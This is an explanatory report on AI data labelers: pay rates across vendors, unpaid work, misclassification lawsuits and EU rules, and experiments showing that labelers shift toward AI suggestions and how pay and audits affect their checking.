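Vendors offer very different rates for similar work. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects hourly rates from vendors' public job boards, and on December 4, 2026 it covered 3,988 open roles. For roles open to US residents, the best-paying vendor typically advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. The median rate was $90 an hour both for mathematics and science and for red-teaming and AI safety, where labelers try to make a model misbehave. The gap was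 widest in the law, medicine and finance category, where Surge AI advertised a median of $300 and Volga Partners $24.

The site also compares vendors within narrower fields:

| Field | Highest vendor median | Lowest vendor median | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 4.9 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 7.1 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 10.0 |
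| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 3.7 |

These are advertised rates gathered by a job board, and they don't show what labelers earn. A role may offer five hours of work or none, and the rate doesn't account for unpaid tests and training. Two vendors may also require different levels of experience for their legal roles, or recruit in different countries. Even so, a labeler who could move from the worst-paying vendor to the best would typically gain more than one who doubled their speed at an unchanged piece rate. Moving is difficult because vendors require new tests, often unpaid, and nondisclosure agreements stop labelers from describing their past work on a résumé.

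Some individual offers are even higher. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour in October.

A high hourly rate doesn't necessarily mean a high income. Ngo (2025), in *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*, gives Mercor's average rate as $90 an hour, but the daily total that The Star reported in August 2026 comes to about $133 per contractor. If the average rate was still $90, contractors averaged about an hour and a half of paid work a day.

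### Pay in low-wage countries

Kenyan labelers often earn only a few dollars a day. At $400 an hour, one minute of an attorney's time costs $6.67, probably more than many of these labelers make in a day. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes a former labeler, Michael Geoffrey Asia, who spent eight hours a day annotating pornography before starting a second job posing as an AI companion. Asia is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, which campaigns in Kenya for better pay and mental health care.

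Other figures for poorer countries are similarly low. ICCR cites an International Labour Organization estimate that many labelers on online platforms earn as little as $2 an hour once unpaid time is included. For every paid hour, they spend about 20 unpaid minutes on tasks such as looking for work. A 2023 study reported by TIME covered 250 workers on the five platforms AI companies used most to find gig workers. They spent 26.8% of their time on unpaid tasks and, counting that time, earned an average of $2.15 an hour.

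Piecework can pay poorly in rich countries too. *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work* (2021) used a browser plugin to follow 100 people on Mechanical Turk through 40,903 tasks. Their median wage was $3.76 an hour before counting any unpaid time. Three labelers whom AlgorithmWatch interviewed in Portugal, the United States and Germany estimated their real hourly earnings from Outlier at about $4, less than $5, and $7. These are individual recollections, and Outlier's rates varied between projects.

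The more a labeler's time costs, the more a developer gains by saving it. A minute saved is worth $6.67 at the attorney's rate, 25 cents at $15 an hour and about 3 cents at $2. An AI assistant may not be worth building and testing for the lowest-paid labelers, but it would pay for itself quickly among lawyers and doctors. AI suggestions might then spread fastest in expert work, where checking an answer can require nearly as much reading as writing one does.

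### From generalists to experts

For years, much of the demand was for people who could write and rate ordinary chatbot answers. According to 凤凰网, concern grew in 2024 and 2025 that chatbots trained on such ratings had learned to sound clever without becoming reliable enough for professional work. Developers have since spent billions of dollars on experts who can define what good work looks like in their fields. Three 19-year-olds founded Mercor in 2023 to match technology companies with engineers abroad, then turned it into a data business after AI developers kept asking for professionals.

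Expert work can be as insecure as any other. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes how vendors treat professionals as expendable even when they can earn $150 an hour or more. Katya, who had lost content-marketing work to AI, enjoyed writing questions and grading criteria for Mercor and thought the pay was good. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. She had been saving for the first and last months' rent on an apartment. When Mercor offered her another project, she had 45 minutes on a Sunday evening to sign the contract and join the introductory call. She accepted and worked until she had to sleep.

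A degree doesn't always lead to expert tasks or expert pay. A labeler with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a vendor recruited biology specialists but, except for one task, gave them the same work as everyone else. Developers can also reduce their need for experts by changing their instructions. AWU-CWA and TechEquity write that Google used to encourage labelers to skip specialized answers they weren't qualified to judge, but in late 2024 began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood.

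### What US labelers reported

The *Ghost Workers* study gives the most detailed picture of ordinary labelers in the United States. Between April and July 2025, the union and TechEquity surveyed 160 people who worked for 28 vendors, and interviewed 15 of them. The sample included content moderators and technical writers as well as labelers. The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year, and a quarter of respondents relied on public assistance. Full-time employees and independent contractors both reported median wages of about $21 an hour, compared with $14.60 for part-time employees, who made up 45% of the sample.

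Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and about a quarter spent more than eight. Only 30% said their employer paid them when no tasks were available. A labeler with the median wage and hours who waits eight unpaid hours a week averages $11.76 an hour. Vendors did not pay 26% of all respondents and 56% of contractors for training, and did not pay 53% for qualification tests.

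More than four in five respondents also said that, at least once a month, they received tasks they hadn't had enough training for. One GlobalLogic labeler described having to reach 97% accuracy with almost no training, using written guidelines that didn't cover the range of AI answers that came up each day.

Sixty-nine percent of respondents were given an "average estimated time" for each task. More than half of them said the times were often too short for accurate work, which could affect how carefully they check an AI's suggestions. Competition between vendors added to the pressure. One labeler recalled a manager telling staff to get their times down or lose their jobs, because the vendor hadn't yet won the Google project. This is close to the ratchet effect, since the vendor offers the client faster work and the labelers have to deliver it.

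AI tools can also create work that the estimate left out. Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer at Accenture whose team uses AI tools on Google projects, said the writers seemed to spend a quarter of their day on complaints about quality errors. The client wanted proof that its own tool had introduced the errors, so the writers searched old versions of the text. They then had to fix the errors regardless of who was to blame.

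The survey probably overstates how common such problems are. The organizers tested it on union members and circulated it on social media and through worker networks, which may have attracted people with grievances. Its 160 responses can't show how the typical US labeler fares. But time limits and unpaid training also come up repeatedly in AlgorithmWatch's interviews, which reporters conducted separately and in several countries.

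### Why people take the work

Many respondents to the same survey wanted to keep their jobs. They valued working from home and choosing their hours, and 34% reported a disability. One had returned to online work after catching Covid three times in a campus job. Some had made friends with colleagues they knew only online. An annotator in Indonesia told AlgorithmWatch that "annotation is my passion" and complained only that no project was available that month.

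Vendors make a similar case. Xiaote Zhu, Outlier's general manager, calls the platform "a flexible, low-commitment option for earning additional income" and says tens of thousands of people earned hundreds of millions of dollars on it in a year. That description fits some labelers well. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* reports on a survey of more than 5,000 platform data workers that classed 73% as "explorers", who often do the work temporarily or occasionally. Another 10% were "enthusiasts", who tend to be older and have above-average household incomes. The remaining 16% supplemented another income or depended on the work.

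Counting people may give a misleading impression of who does the labeling, since a full-time worker produces far more labels than someone who logs in occasionally. If the rate falls, occasional workers who label as a pastime can stop, while full-time workers who need the money may have to work longer.

### Musen and Nova

Vendors can reset pay quickly, as Mercor did in November 2025. Its Musen project, which employed some 5,000 people at its peak, paid labelers a base rate of $21 an hour to analyze videos for Instagram and Facebook. Wilkins, in *AI Companies Are Treating Their Workers Like Human Garbage*, names Meta as the client. The labelers expected the work to last until the end of the year, but on November 11 Mercor told them the project was over. Soon afterwards, it offered them places on another project, Nova, at $16 an hour. One contractor who moved said the work was nearly identical.

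Mercor attributed the closure to "project scope changes". In its offer emails, it explained the lower rate by citing steadier work and higher limits on weekly hours. Chief executive Brendan Foody said the job descriptions had made clear that Musen was temporary. Ngo reports that a spokesperson called the contractors' claims "inaccurate" without giving details.

The rate fell by 24%, so a labeler would have to work 31% more hours to earn the same amount. Someone who had worked 29 hours a week on Musen would need to work 38 on Nova. If the pauses some contractors reported on Musen had kept people well below the hours they wanted, they could have earned more per week on Nova, as Mercor's argument about stability implies. Neither Mercor nor the contractors have published the hours needed to check this.

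There is no evidence that AI assistance caused the cut. A tighter budget at Meta or a surplus of applicants could explain it equally well. The case does show that a vendor can lower the rate for thousands of people at once, whether or not their work has become faster. One contractor who accepted the offer said most colleagues had wanted to boycott it but couldn't afford to. Labelers in that position would struggle to keep the benefit of any time they saved, even if they could prove they had saved it.

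### Contractor or employee?

A minimum wage limits how far a rate can fall, but in the United States it protects only employees. Many vendors classify labelers as independent contractors, who also have no right to overtime pay. If a vendor halves a piece rate and a slow labeler then makes $5 an hour, the vendor has to raise that pay to the minimum wage only if the labeler is an employee. Contractor status also makes it easier to leave training and waiting time unpaid.

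Several lawsuits dispute this classification. McKinney v. Scale AI, filed in San Francisco in December 2024, has gone furthest. It alleged that Scale took screenshots of labelers' computers and docked their pay when tasks ran over its time estimates. *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million*, by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers, explains that California presumes a worker is an employee unless the company proves three things: that it doesn't control the work, that the work falls outside its usual business, and that the worker runs an independent business of the same kind. A company that sells labeled data would find the second hard to prove.

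Scale denied liability but agreed to pay $12.5 million, and the court has preliminarily approved the settlement. It covers people who labeled for Scale while living in California between December 10, 2020 and February 28, 2026. Because the parties settled before trial, no court has decided whether these labelers were employees, and the settlement doesn't bind other vendors.

The other cases are at earlier stages. A proposed class action from May 2025 accuses Surge AI of misclassifying its labelers under California law (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit*). A similar complaint against Mercor, filed in a federal court in Texas in May 2026, covers more than 30,000 people (Koo, 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*). In June, Mercor asked the judge to send the dispute to private arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker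 Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). If the judge agrees, labelers may have to bring their claims individually, which would make small wage claims much less worth pursuing.

US regulators have put less pressure on vendors. The federal Department of Labor dropped an investigation into Scale in May 2025 (Babu, 2025, *US Department of Labor closes investigation into Scale AI*). On the same day, a former employee filed another suit against Scale alleging wage theft, according to Gazetteer SF.

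The European Union's Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, is broader and covers many labelers. It gave member states until December 2, 2026 to change their national laws. The directive applies to people who work in the EU through a digital labour platform, even entirely online, wherever the platform has its headquarters. A platform falls under the directive if it organizes paid work by individuals at a client's request, operates at least partly online, and uses automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. Outlier, which uses on-screen timers, appears to fit that definition, but a vendor that manages its labelers without such automated systems might not.

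Under the directive, a labeler in Portugal or Germany who can show facts indicating that the platform directs and controls the work is presumed to be an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. A labeler who succeeds would be covered by the national minimum wage where one exists, which would make unpaid training and steep cuts in piece rates harder to sustain. Even if a labeler remains self-employed, a human rather than software must make any decision to suspend or close their account. The directive doesn't cover people who work outside the EU, so a labeler in Nairobi isn't protected even when the client is European.

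## Do AI suggestions change the labels people give?

Labelers who see AI suggestions give labels closer to the AI's. In an experiment with several hundred labelers, suggestions roughly doubled the share of the AI's labels that most labelers also chose. It is harder to tell whether this makes the labels better or worse, because labelers end up closer to the AI whether they learn from a good suggestion or copy it without thinking.

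### An experiment with conversation quotes

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara ran the experiment for *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* and registered their hypotheses in advance. They used 200 quotes from group conversations about Covid and vaccination in New York and 200 from conversations about life in Boston. Labelers from the online research platform Prolific marked the themes in each quote for $12 an hour. The New York quotes had 20 possible labels, such as "Family & Friends" for relatives or friends who had influenced a health decision. A quote could have several labels or none.

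For the New York quotes, one group worked unaided. Three groups saw labels from OpenAI's GPT-4, one as a list of suggested tags, one as the same list with a note that it came from AI, and one as highlighted options on the answer form. A fifth group saw a list from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. A partial repeat with the Boston quotes had one unaided group and one that saw GPT-4's list.

Five people labeled each quote in each of the seven groups. At 20 quotes per person, that takes 350 people, the number in the published abstract. The preprint reports 410 and doesn't explain the difference, but it mentions that some tasks passed from one person to another and that some people labeled fewer than 20 quotes.

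Labelers took longer with suggestions, averaging between 66 and 91 seconds per New York quote compared with 54 seconds unaided, perhaps partly because they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. Labelers with suggestions reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task. But they failed the test questions mixed in with the quotes about as often as unaided labelers, so their understanding may not have improved. The test questions could detect only basic misunderstandings, because they were easy ones on which nearly everyone had agreed in a trial.

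The labels changed a great deal. The table gives the share of GPT-4's labels for the New York quotes that the labelers also chose, by how many of the five labelers had to agree.

| Labelers who had to agree | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---:|---:|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover all three formats, so disclosing that the suggestions came from an AI didn't discourage labelers from accepting them. Highlighting the labels on the form produced the highest rate of unanimous acceptance, at 38%.

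A doubtful AI suggestion can look plausible. In one quote that the researchers reproduce, the speaker praises a place called Phipps for its children's activities and adds, "You come, you get jobs." The AI suggested the label "Employers", which, under the instructions, applies only to workplaces that played a part in someone's health decisions. The quote doesn't mention health, but a labeler who glances at the word "jobs" could easily accept the suggestion.

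### How the AI's test score rose

Schroeder and colleagues built one answer key from the majority choices of the unaided labelers and another from the majority choices of labelers who had seen GPT-4's list. They then scored GPT-4's original labels against both keys, using a measure called F1. It combines precision, the share of the AI's labels that are also in the key, with recall, the share of the key's labels that the AI found:

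**F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)**

F1 is 1 if the AI's labels match the key exactly and 0 if they have none in common.

The label "Basing decisions on data" applies to speakers who considered evidence when deciding about vaccination. A majority of unaided labelers gave it to 4 of the 200 New York quotes, and a majority of assisted labelers gave it to 19. This example assumes GPT-4 suggested the label for 18 quotes, because that number reproduces the published F1 scores.

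| Answer key | Quotes with the label in the key | Matches with GPT-4's 18 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unaided labelers | 4 | 4 | 22% | 100% | 0.36 |
| Labelers who saw GPT-4's list | 19 | 15 | 83% | 79% | 0.81 |

GPT-4's answers are the same in both rows. Of its 18 labels, 14 count as false alarms with the first key but only 3 with the second, because labelers had accepted most of the others.

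Across all 20 labels, GPT-4's average F1 rose from 0.47 when the answer key came from unaided labelers to 0.79 when it came from assisted ones. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the key came from labelers who had seen Llama's list. GPT-4's largest gain was on "Health Education & Support", from 0.20 to 0.76. Its score on "Employers" rose from 0.50 to 0.91. Its score on "Discussion of post-pandemic future" stayed at 0.81, probably because people and the AI already mostly agreed on that label.

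Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that testing a model on labels it has influenced is bad practice. A team can still do this by accident if it has an AI label its data, asks people to approve the labels, and later uses the approved data to evaluate the AI. Assisted labels can also mislead people who never test a model. In the New York quotes, "Basing decisions on data" rose from the least common of three personal motivations to a tie for second, so a health department could reach a different conclusion about why people got vaccinated.

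Search engine researchers have tested using AI labels as the answer key without any human review. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) used UMBRELA, a GPT-4o tool that grades how relevant a passage is to a search query, on 77 sets of search results from 19 teams. Ranking the sets by UMBRELA's grades gave much the same order as ranking them by the grades of professional human assessors.

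But teams could also use UMBRELA to sort their own results before submitting them. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) simulates this. Sorting with UMBRELA also improved the results by human standards, so teams would have good reason to do it. When UMBRELA then graded results it had already sorted, its scores were substantially higher than the human ones. Kendall's τ, a measure of how well two rankings match, fell to 0.63, which means the rankings put nearly one pair in five in opposite order. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) repeats the demonstration and considers UMBRELA's grades valid for systems that don't use such a tool themselves.

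Having people check the AI's grades did not prevent GPT-4's score from rising by 0.32 in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, where five people had looked at every quote.

### The same people with and without suggestions

Schroeder and colleagues compared separate groups of labelers. Another approach is to have the same people label with and without AI suggestions, so that differences between individuals can't explain the result.

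In *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?*, Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026) had people label social media comments about the housing market, first unaided and then, on a different dataset, by correcting an AI's labels. The labelers recorded how concerned each writer was, which factors the writer thought affected affordability, and what the writer believed was making things better or worse. When they corrected the AI's labels, they agreed with each other much more, and there were significant changes in how often labels were used and which ones appeared together.

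The AI's own labels didn't shift in a similar way between the two datasets, which makes it less likely that the change came from different kinds of comments. Practice is harder to rule out, because the unaided round came first and people who have worked on a task for a while may agree more even without help.

In *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) wanted to check DeepSeek-V3's labels for Polish texts before training smaller models on such labels. Two labelers reviewed 40 texts with the model's answers already in view and corrected any they disagreed with. For each text, they decided whether each of 24 descriptions applied, such as "sad", "ironic" or "trustworthy". The labelers agreed with each other and with the model 70% to 80% of the time.

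The researchers then hid the model's answers and had the labelers decide for themselves. Agreement fell only slightly, but the work took about 50% longer. So they showed the answers again and had the labelers check another 160 texts.

The small drop in agreement is weak evidence against a strong effect of suggestions. With only two labelers, one person's habits could decide the result, and the researchers give no exact agreement figures for the blind round. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the labelers saw the same 40 texts again. If they did, they may have remembered the model's answers.

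Langner and colleagues conclude that the model's labels align strongly with human judgement. The model's positive specific agreement (calculated in the same way as F1) with the two labelers was 0.82 and 0.80, compared with 0.79 between the labelers. This is less impressive than it would normally be, because the labelers had done most or all of their checking with the AI's answers in view, so some of the agreement may come from the suggestions.

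Experienced professionals may be harder to sway. The search study by Upadhyay and colleagues used assessors from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has organized such evaluations for decades. In two of its conditions, UMBRELA first removed the passages it labeled irrelevant, and the assessors graded the rest. When the assessors couldn't see UMBRELA's grades, they rejected an average of 52 of the 188 remaining passages per search topic as irrelevant, or 28%. When they could see the grades, they still overruled UMBRELA on 46 of 195, or 24%. The two conditions covered different topics, with about 30 in each, so the 4-point difference may have nothing to do with seeing the grades.

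### Learning or copying?

A labeler who follows a suggestion may be correcting an oversight rather than showing bias. The New York task had 20 labels, and a labeler working alone could easily overlook one that applied. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a multilingual project in which labelers inferred facts about speakers from what they said. The labelers saw the AI's answers only after recording their own, and an expert then reviewed the disagreements. In several cases the AI was right and people had missed a clue. For example, one speaker remarked in Italian that a dish didn't look vegetarian, which suggested that the speaker was a vegetarian.

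Accepting suggestions without understanding them can even be rational. Suppose an AI is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no items, a labeler working alone is right on 70, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on about 34 items, and the AI will be right on about 27 of those and the labeler on about 7. If the labeler can't tell when the AI is wrong, the best policy is to accept every suggestion. The table compares this labeler with one who works alone and with an ideal one who changes an answer only when the AI is right.

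| Labeler | Labels right | AI errors caught | AI's score with these labels as the key |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Works alone | 70 | 7 of 10 | 66% |
| Accepts every suggestion | 90 | 0 of 10 | 100% |
| Accepts only correct suggestions | 97 | 7 of 10 | 93% |

Accepting every AI suggestion raises the labeler's accuracy by 20 percentage points, which might be worthwhile for training data. But the labels are useless as an answer key, even though the labeler has done nothing irrational.

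Scoring the AI against the unaided labels understates its accuracy, giving 66% instead of the true 90%, because the labeler's own mistakes count against the AI. The same problem probably affects the unaided labels in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment. Unaided labelers showed only low to medium agreement in a trial before the main study, so GPT-4's score of 0.47 may well be too low, just as 0.79 is probably too high. Using more unaided labelers would reduce this error. In the example, a majority vote of five unaided labelers with unrelated errors would be right on about 84 items and give the AI a score of 77%, while five labelers who accepted every suggestion would still give it 100%.

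Overall agreement with the AI, which also rose among the policy experts in Choi and colleagues' study, therefore can't show whether labelers are learning. A labeler who accepts every suggestion and one who accepts only correct suggestions give the same labels on the 90 items where the AI is right, and differ only on the ten where it is wrong. A fair test requires identifying those ten items with a reference that the AI hasn't influenced, then comparing how accurately people label them with and without suggestions.

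Some evidence supports the worry that people copy AI suggestions. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, an essay on testing AI systems, cites a 2024 experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which people either saw a system's assessment first or made their own first. Those who saw the system's first usually agreed with it even when it was wrong. Learning from the system can't explain why someone adopts a wrong answer they would otherwise have avoided, though reasonable trust in a usually reliable system might.

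The essay recommends against having people correct an AI's scores, but it doesn't regard unaided grading as a complete solution. People who grade long answers with no support overlook relevant information and change their criteria as they go.

### When there is no single right answer

Some tasks don't have the kind of wrong answers this test needs. If a developer asks whether a joke is offensive, people may disagree because they have different experiences or values. The disagreement is then part of what the developer needs to know, for example to predict how many users a chatbot's joke would upset.

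Suppose 40% of people find a comment offensive, and an AI suggests that it isn't. If half of those people accept the suggestion, the measured share falls to 20%. With five labelers per comment and a majority vote, the chance that the comment is labeled "offensive" drops from 32% to 6%. Agreement among labelers rises, which usually looks like better quality, but the developer now underestimates the share of people who find the comment offensive by half.

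*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) raises a similar concern about replacing people with AI judges on contested questions, such as what counts as hate speech. AI judges tend to agree with each other more than people do, so a team that values agreement may prefer them and overlook real differences of opinion. AI suggestions could have a milder version of this effect even when people formally make the final decision. Francis and colleagues interpret their housing results this way, as an "erosion of human subjectivity".

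A changed answer on such a task can still be an improvement, because a suggestion might alert the labeler to an insult they didn't recognize or sarcasm they missed. Labeling the New York quotes involves both clear-cut and subjective judgments. The instructions define each label, so "Employers" is wrong for a quote that has nothing to do with health decisions. But two careful readers could reasonably disagree about whether a speaker sounds hopeful or afraid.

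Researchers could separate lost opinions from corrected slips by having people label the same items twice without suggestions, some time apart, and then a third time with them. If someone gives the same minority answer twice and abandons it only when an AI suggests another, the suggestion probably displaced a settled view. If their first two answers differ, they may have been careless or unsure, and the AI's suggestion may have helped. Neither Schroeder and colleagues nor Langner and colleagues collected repeated unaided labels, so their results can't show how much of the convergence came from lost opinions.

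## Do pay and time limits change how carefully suggestions are checked?

A labeler who sees an AI suggestion has to decide how long to spend checking it. Careful checking takes time the labeler could spend on other paid work, and often its only financial reward is avoiding a possible penalty. Under ordinary audits, that reward can be worth less than what the labeler could earn in the same time. In experiments, bonuses for accuracy have had little or no effect. Extra time seems to help somewhat, but not with errors the labeler doesn't know how to recognize.

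### When does checking pay?

Suppose a vendor audits a share of each labeler's work and imposes a penalty for every wrong label it finds. Checking a suggestion then pays when

**audit rate × chance the suggestion is wrong × chance of noticing × penalty > value of the time spent**

The financial benefit of checking a suggestion is the penalty a labeler can expect to avoid. If the vendor audits 5% of labels, 5% of suggestions are wrong, a labeler who checks notices 90% of errors, and the penalty is $20, checking is worth 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.9 × $20, or 4.5 cents. If checking takes 30 seconds and the labeler could otherwise earn $18 an hour, it costs 15 cents, so a labeler who cared only about money would accept the suggestion without reading it.

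To make checking pay for labelers, the vendor would have to raise the audit rate to about 17% or the penalty to about $67. If an audit costs 30 cents, the higher audit rate raises the cost of auditing from 1.5 to 5 cents per label. The higher penalty would also reduce the earnings of careful labelers. A labeler who checks everything still misses 10% of the errors, and a 5% audit would find one of those misses in every 4,000 labels on average. At 30 seconds a label, this labeler would lose $67 every 33 hours, or about $2 of the $18 earned each hour. If the vendor instead dismissed people for a single bad label, checking would pay, but careful labelers would be dismissed after an average of only 33 hours of work.

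The incentive shrinks as the AI improves:

| Suggestions that are wrong | Value of checking | Audit rate needed with a $20 penalty | Penalty needed with 5% audits |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 18¢ | 4% | $17 |
| 10% | 9¢ | 8% | $33 |
| 5% | 4.5¢ | 17% | $67 |
| 1% | 0.9¢ | 83% | $333 |
| 0.5% | 0.45¢ | over 100% | $667 |

If the penalty is $20 and the AI is wrong less than about 0.8% of the time, checking would cost a labeler more than it saves, even if the vendor audited every label. A developer can keep the error rate up by planting wrong suggestions.

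Lijo's model shows that a better AI justifies less checking, but the labeler and the developer won't agree on how much less. When 5% of suggestions are wrong, a 30-second check is worthwhile for a developer who pays for the time if a missed error costs more than $3.33. When 1% are wrong, the error has to cost more than $16.67. The vendor finds one in twenty wrong labels and charges the labeler $20 for each, so a wrong label costs the labeler $1 on average. That average doesn't depend on what the error costs the developer, so the two have the same reason to check only if the audit rate times the penalty equals the developer's cost.

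The right side of the formula depends on how the vendor pays. On a piece rate, checking one label leaves less time to earn from the next. With plain hourly pay, the labeler earns the same either way, so even 4.5 cents is enough reason to check unless the vendor punishes slow work. Many US labelers report this pressure. If hourly pay stops at a time limit, any checking after the limit is unpaid.

Labelers rarely know the audit rate or the AI's error rate, so they act on their beliefs about both. Many also want to do the job well regardless of any penalty.

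### Checking emissions figures

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested how 2,784 people responded to some of these incentives. Each person saw ten tables from company reports. Next to each table was a suggested figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions in a given year and "scope", a category such as direct emissions or emissions from purchased electricity. They marked each figure as correct or incorrect.

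The researchers told people that the figures came from an AI but had in fact chosen them by hand, which let them control the errors. They copied the kinds of mistakes that language models had made on similar tables, and used experts' answers as the key. They varied three things at random:

- Half of the labelers had to type the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion.
- Half began with three wrong suggestions, and the rest with three right ones.
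- Half could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if their accuracy was in the top 10%.

The researchers scored everyone on the other seven tables, four of which had wrong suggestions.

People who had to do the extra work of typing a correction rejected fewer suggestions. This led to more undercorrection (accepting wrong suggestions) but less overcorrection (rejecting right ones). They were slightly more accurate overall (68% compared with 66%), but the difference disappeared in a regression that controlled for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time spent.

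In the incentive model, a labeler who notices an error must still spend time typing the correction. At $18 an hour, a 45-second correction costs the labeler 22.5 cents, well below the $1 expected penalty for ignoring the error. But if the vendor audited only 1% of labels, the expected penalty would fall to 20 cents, and the labeler would save money by ignoring the error.

The effect on accuracy also depends on how many suggestions are wrong. More than half of the scored suggestions in this experiment were wrong, far more than most developers would accept. Suppose that only 5 in 100 are wrong, and that having to type makes people 5 percentage points less likely to reject any suggestion, right or wrong. For every 100 suggestions, they would on average wrongly reject 4.75 fewer right ones and catch 0.25 fewer wrong ones. Accuracy would rise even though people caught fewer of the AI's mistakes,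 which is a bad result for a developer who hired them to find those mistakes.

Beck and colleagues propose having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones, so that rejecting a suggestion creates no work for the person who does it. Carion and colleagues divided their image labeling in a similar way to save time.

People did not check the remaining tables more carefully when the first three suggestions were wrong, or less carefully when they were right. They may have judged each table separately, or already held firm beliefs about AI that three examples couldn't change.

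There is some evidence that firm beliefs about AI affect how carefully labelers check its suggestions. A week before the task, 1,230 of the labelers had answered six questions about AI and automation in what looked like an unrelated survey. Those with more negative views caught more of the wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct ones. This fits the incentive model, in which someone who expects more errors has more reason to check. But the researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so another trait that goes with skepticism may explain the result. The labelers who hadn't taken the survey performed much like those who favored AI. Beck and colleagues add that AI researchers, who probably like AI more than most people do, may overlook errors when they check a system's output.

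The bonus for reaching the top 10% had no meaningful effect on accuracy. It was small and hard to win. If careful work raised someone's chance of winning it from 10% to 30%, their expected earnings would rise by 15p, or 1.5p per table. At the task's pay rate, people earned that much in about four seconds, and they were already spending almost a minute on each table.

Lack of effort may not have been the main problem. Labelers caught 82% of figures with a spelling or digit error and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or scope, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for which figures count. On one table from BlackBerry, only 21% of labelers accepted a correct suggestion, because recognizing it as correct required knowing the difference between two ways of calculating emissions from electricity. The rules were on every screen, so labelers who struggled with these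 tables probably needed training more than a reminder to look carefully.

### Do slower labelers make fewer mistakes?

In a simple comparison, Beck and colleagues found almost no relation between accuracy and either total time or time spent on the instructions (the correlations were below 0.04). People spent about 55 seconds on a table whether the suggestion was correct or not, and whether or not they judged it correctly. In the regression, however, slower labelers were more accurate. They made more corrections and missed fewer errors, but also rejected more correct suggestions.

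One possible reason for the difference is that the regression put labelers into four groups by speed. Someone who leaves the screen open during a phone call can distort a simple correlation, but the regression just counts that person in the slowest group. The regression also compared people of similar age, sex, ethnicity and attitudes to AI. Neither analysis can show that giving people more time would make them more accurate, because labelers chose their own pace and the slower ones may already have been more conscientious.

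The task was also short, and ten tables may not be enough for people to tire of typing corrections or grow careless. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025), a dissertation that includes the emissions experiment, reports that labelers in another task became slightly less likely to mark statements as hateful or offensive as they worked.

The emissions experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show whether these people would have done better alone.

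### Clear instructions and a larger bonus

A bonus slightly raised accuracy in an experiment without AI suggestions. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024) had 307 people judge from 100 photographs of building entrances whether a person in a wheelchair could use each one. The participants were split into three groups with different instructions. One group received clear rules that required no steps, no doorstep higher than 2 centimeters, and a handrail on any ramp. Another received incomplete rules that left out the height and the handrail. The third was told only that wheelchair users must be able to enter without help.

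Half of each group could also earn a £3 bonus. The researchers would pick ten of a person's answers at random and pay the bonus if at least eight were right. The base pay was £4.50 for a task that took less than five minutes on average, although the instructions for the bonus group described it as £4.50 an hour.

| Condition | Accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clear rules | 85.6% | 2.95 |
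| General standard | 74.9% | 2.56 |
| With bonus | 80.1% | 3.14 |
| Without bonus | 78.2% | 2.47 |

People with incomplete rules were 76.8% accurate, little better than those with the general standard. The bonus made a statistically significant difference only among people with clear rules. People with both clear rules and the bonus were the most accurate, at 86.7% in the paper's results and 87.5% in its abstract.

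Clear rules were much better value than the bonus. Compared with the general standard, they produced about 11 more right answers per 100 images for 39 seconds of extra work, plus the one-time effort of writing them. The bonus produced about two more for 67 seconds of extra work, plus the payment. A labeler with 80% accuracy would win the £3 bonus about 68% of the time, so each additional right answer cost the researchers a little over £1, compared with base pay of 4.5p per answer.

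Part of the advantage of clear rules comes from the scoring, because Laux and colleagues used the same rules to write the answer key. Someone given the general standard could sensibly decide that a wheelchair user can manage a ramp without a handrail, and still be marked wrong. Laux and colleagues acknowledge this objection, but reply that people given the rules still made mistakes, and that accessibility labels should follow building codes instead of each labeler's opinion.

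They also take the results as support for paying labelers better, but the experiment tested a reward for accurate answers, not a higher wage. Studies cited by Beck and colleagues found that higher fixed pay doesn't consistently improve labels, and the findings on performance bonuses are also mixed.

### Why did only one bonus help?

The two experiments had similar results, since the successful bonus raised accuracy by only 2 percentage points and Beck and colleagues saw no gain. But their study had nine times as many participants and could detect a 2-point difference, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference between the results.

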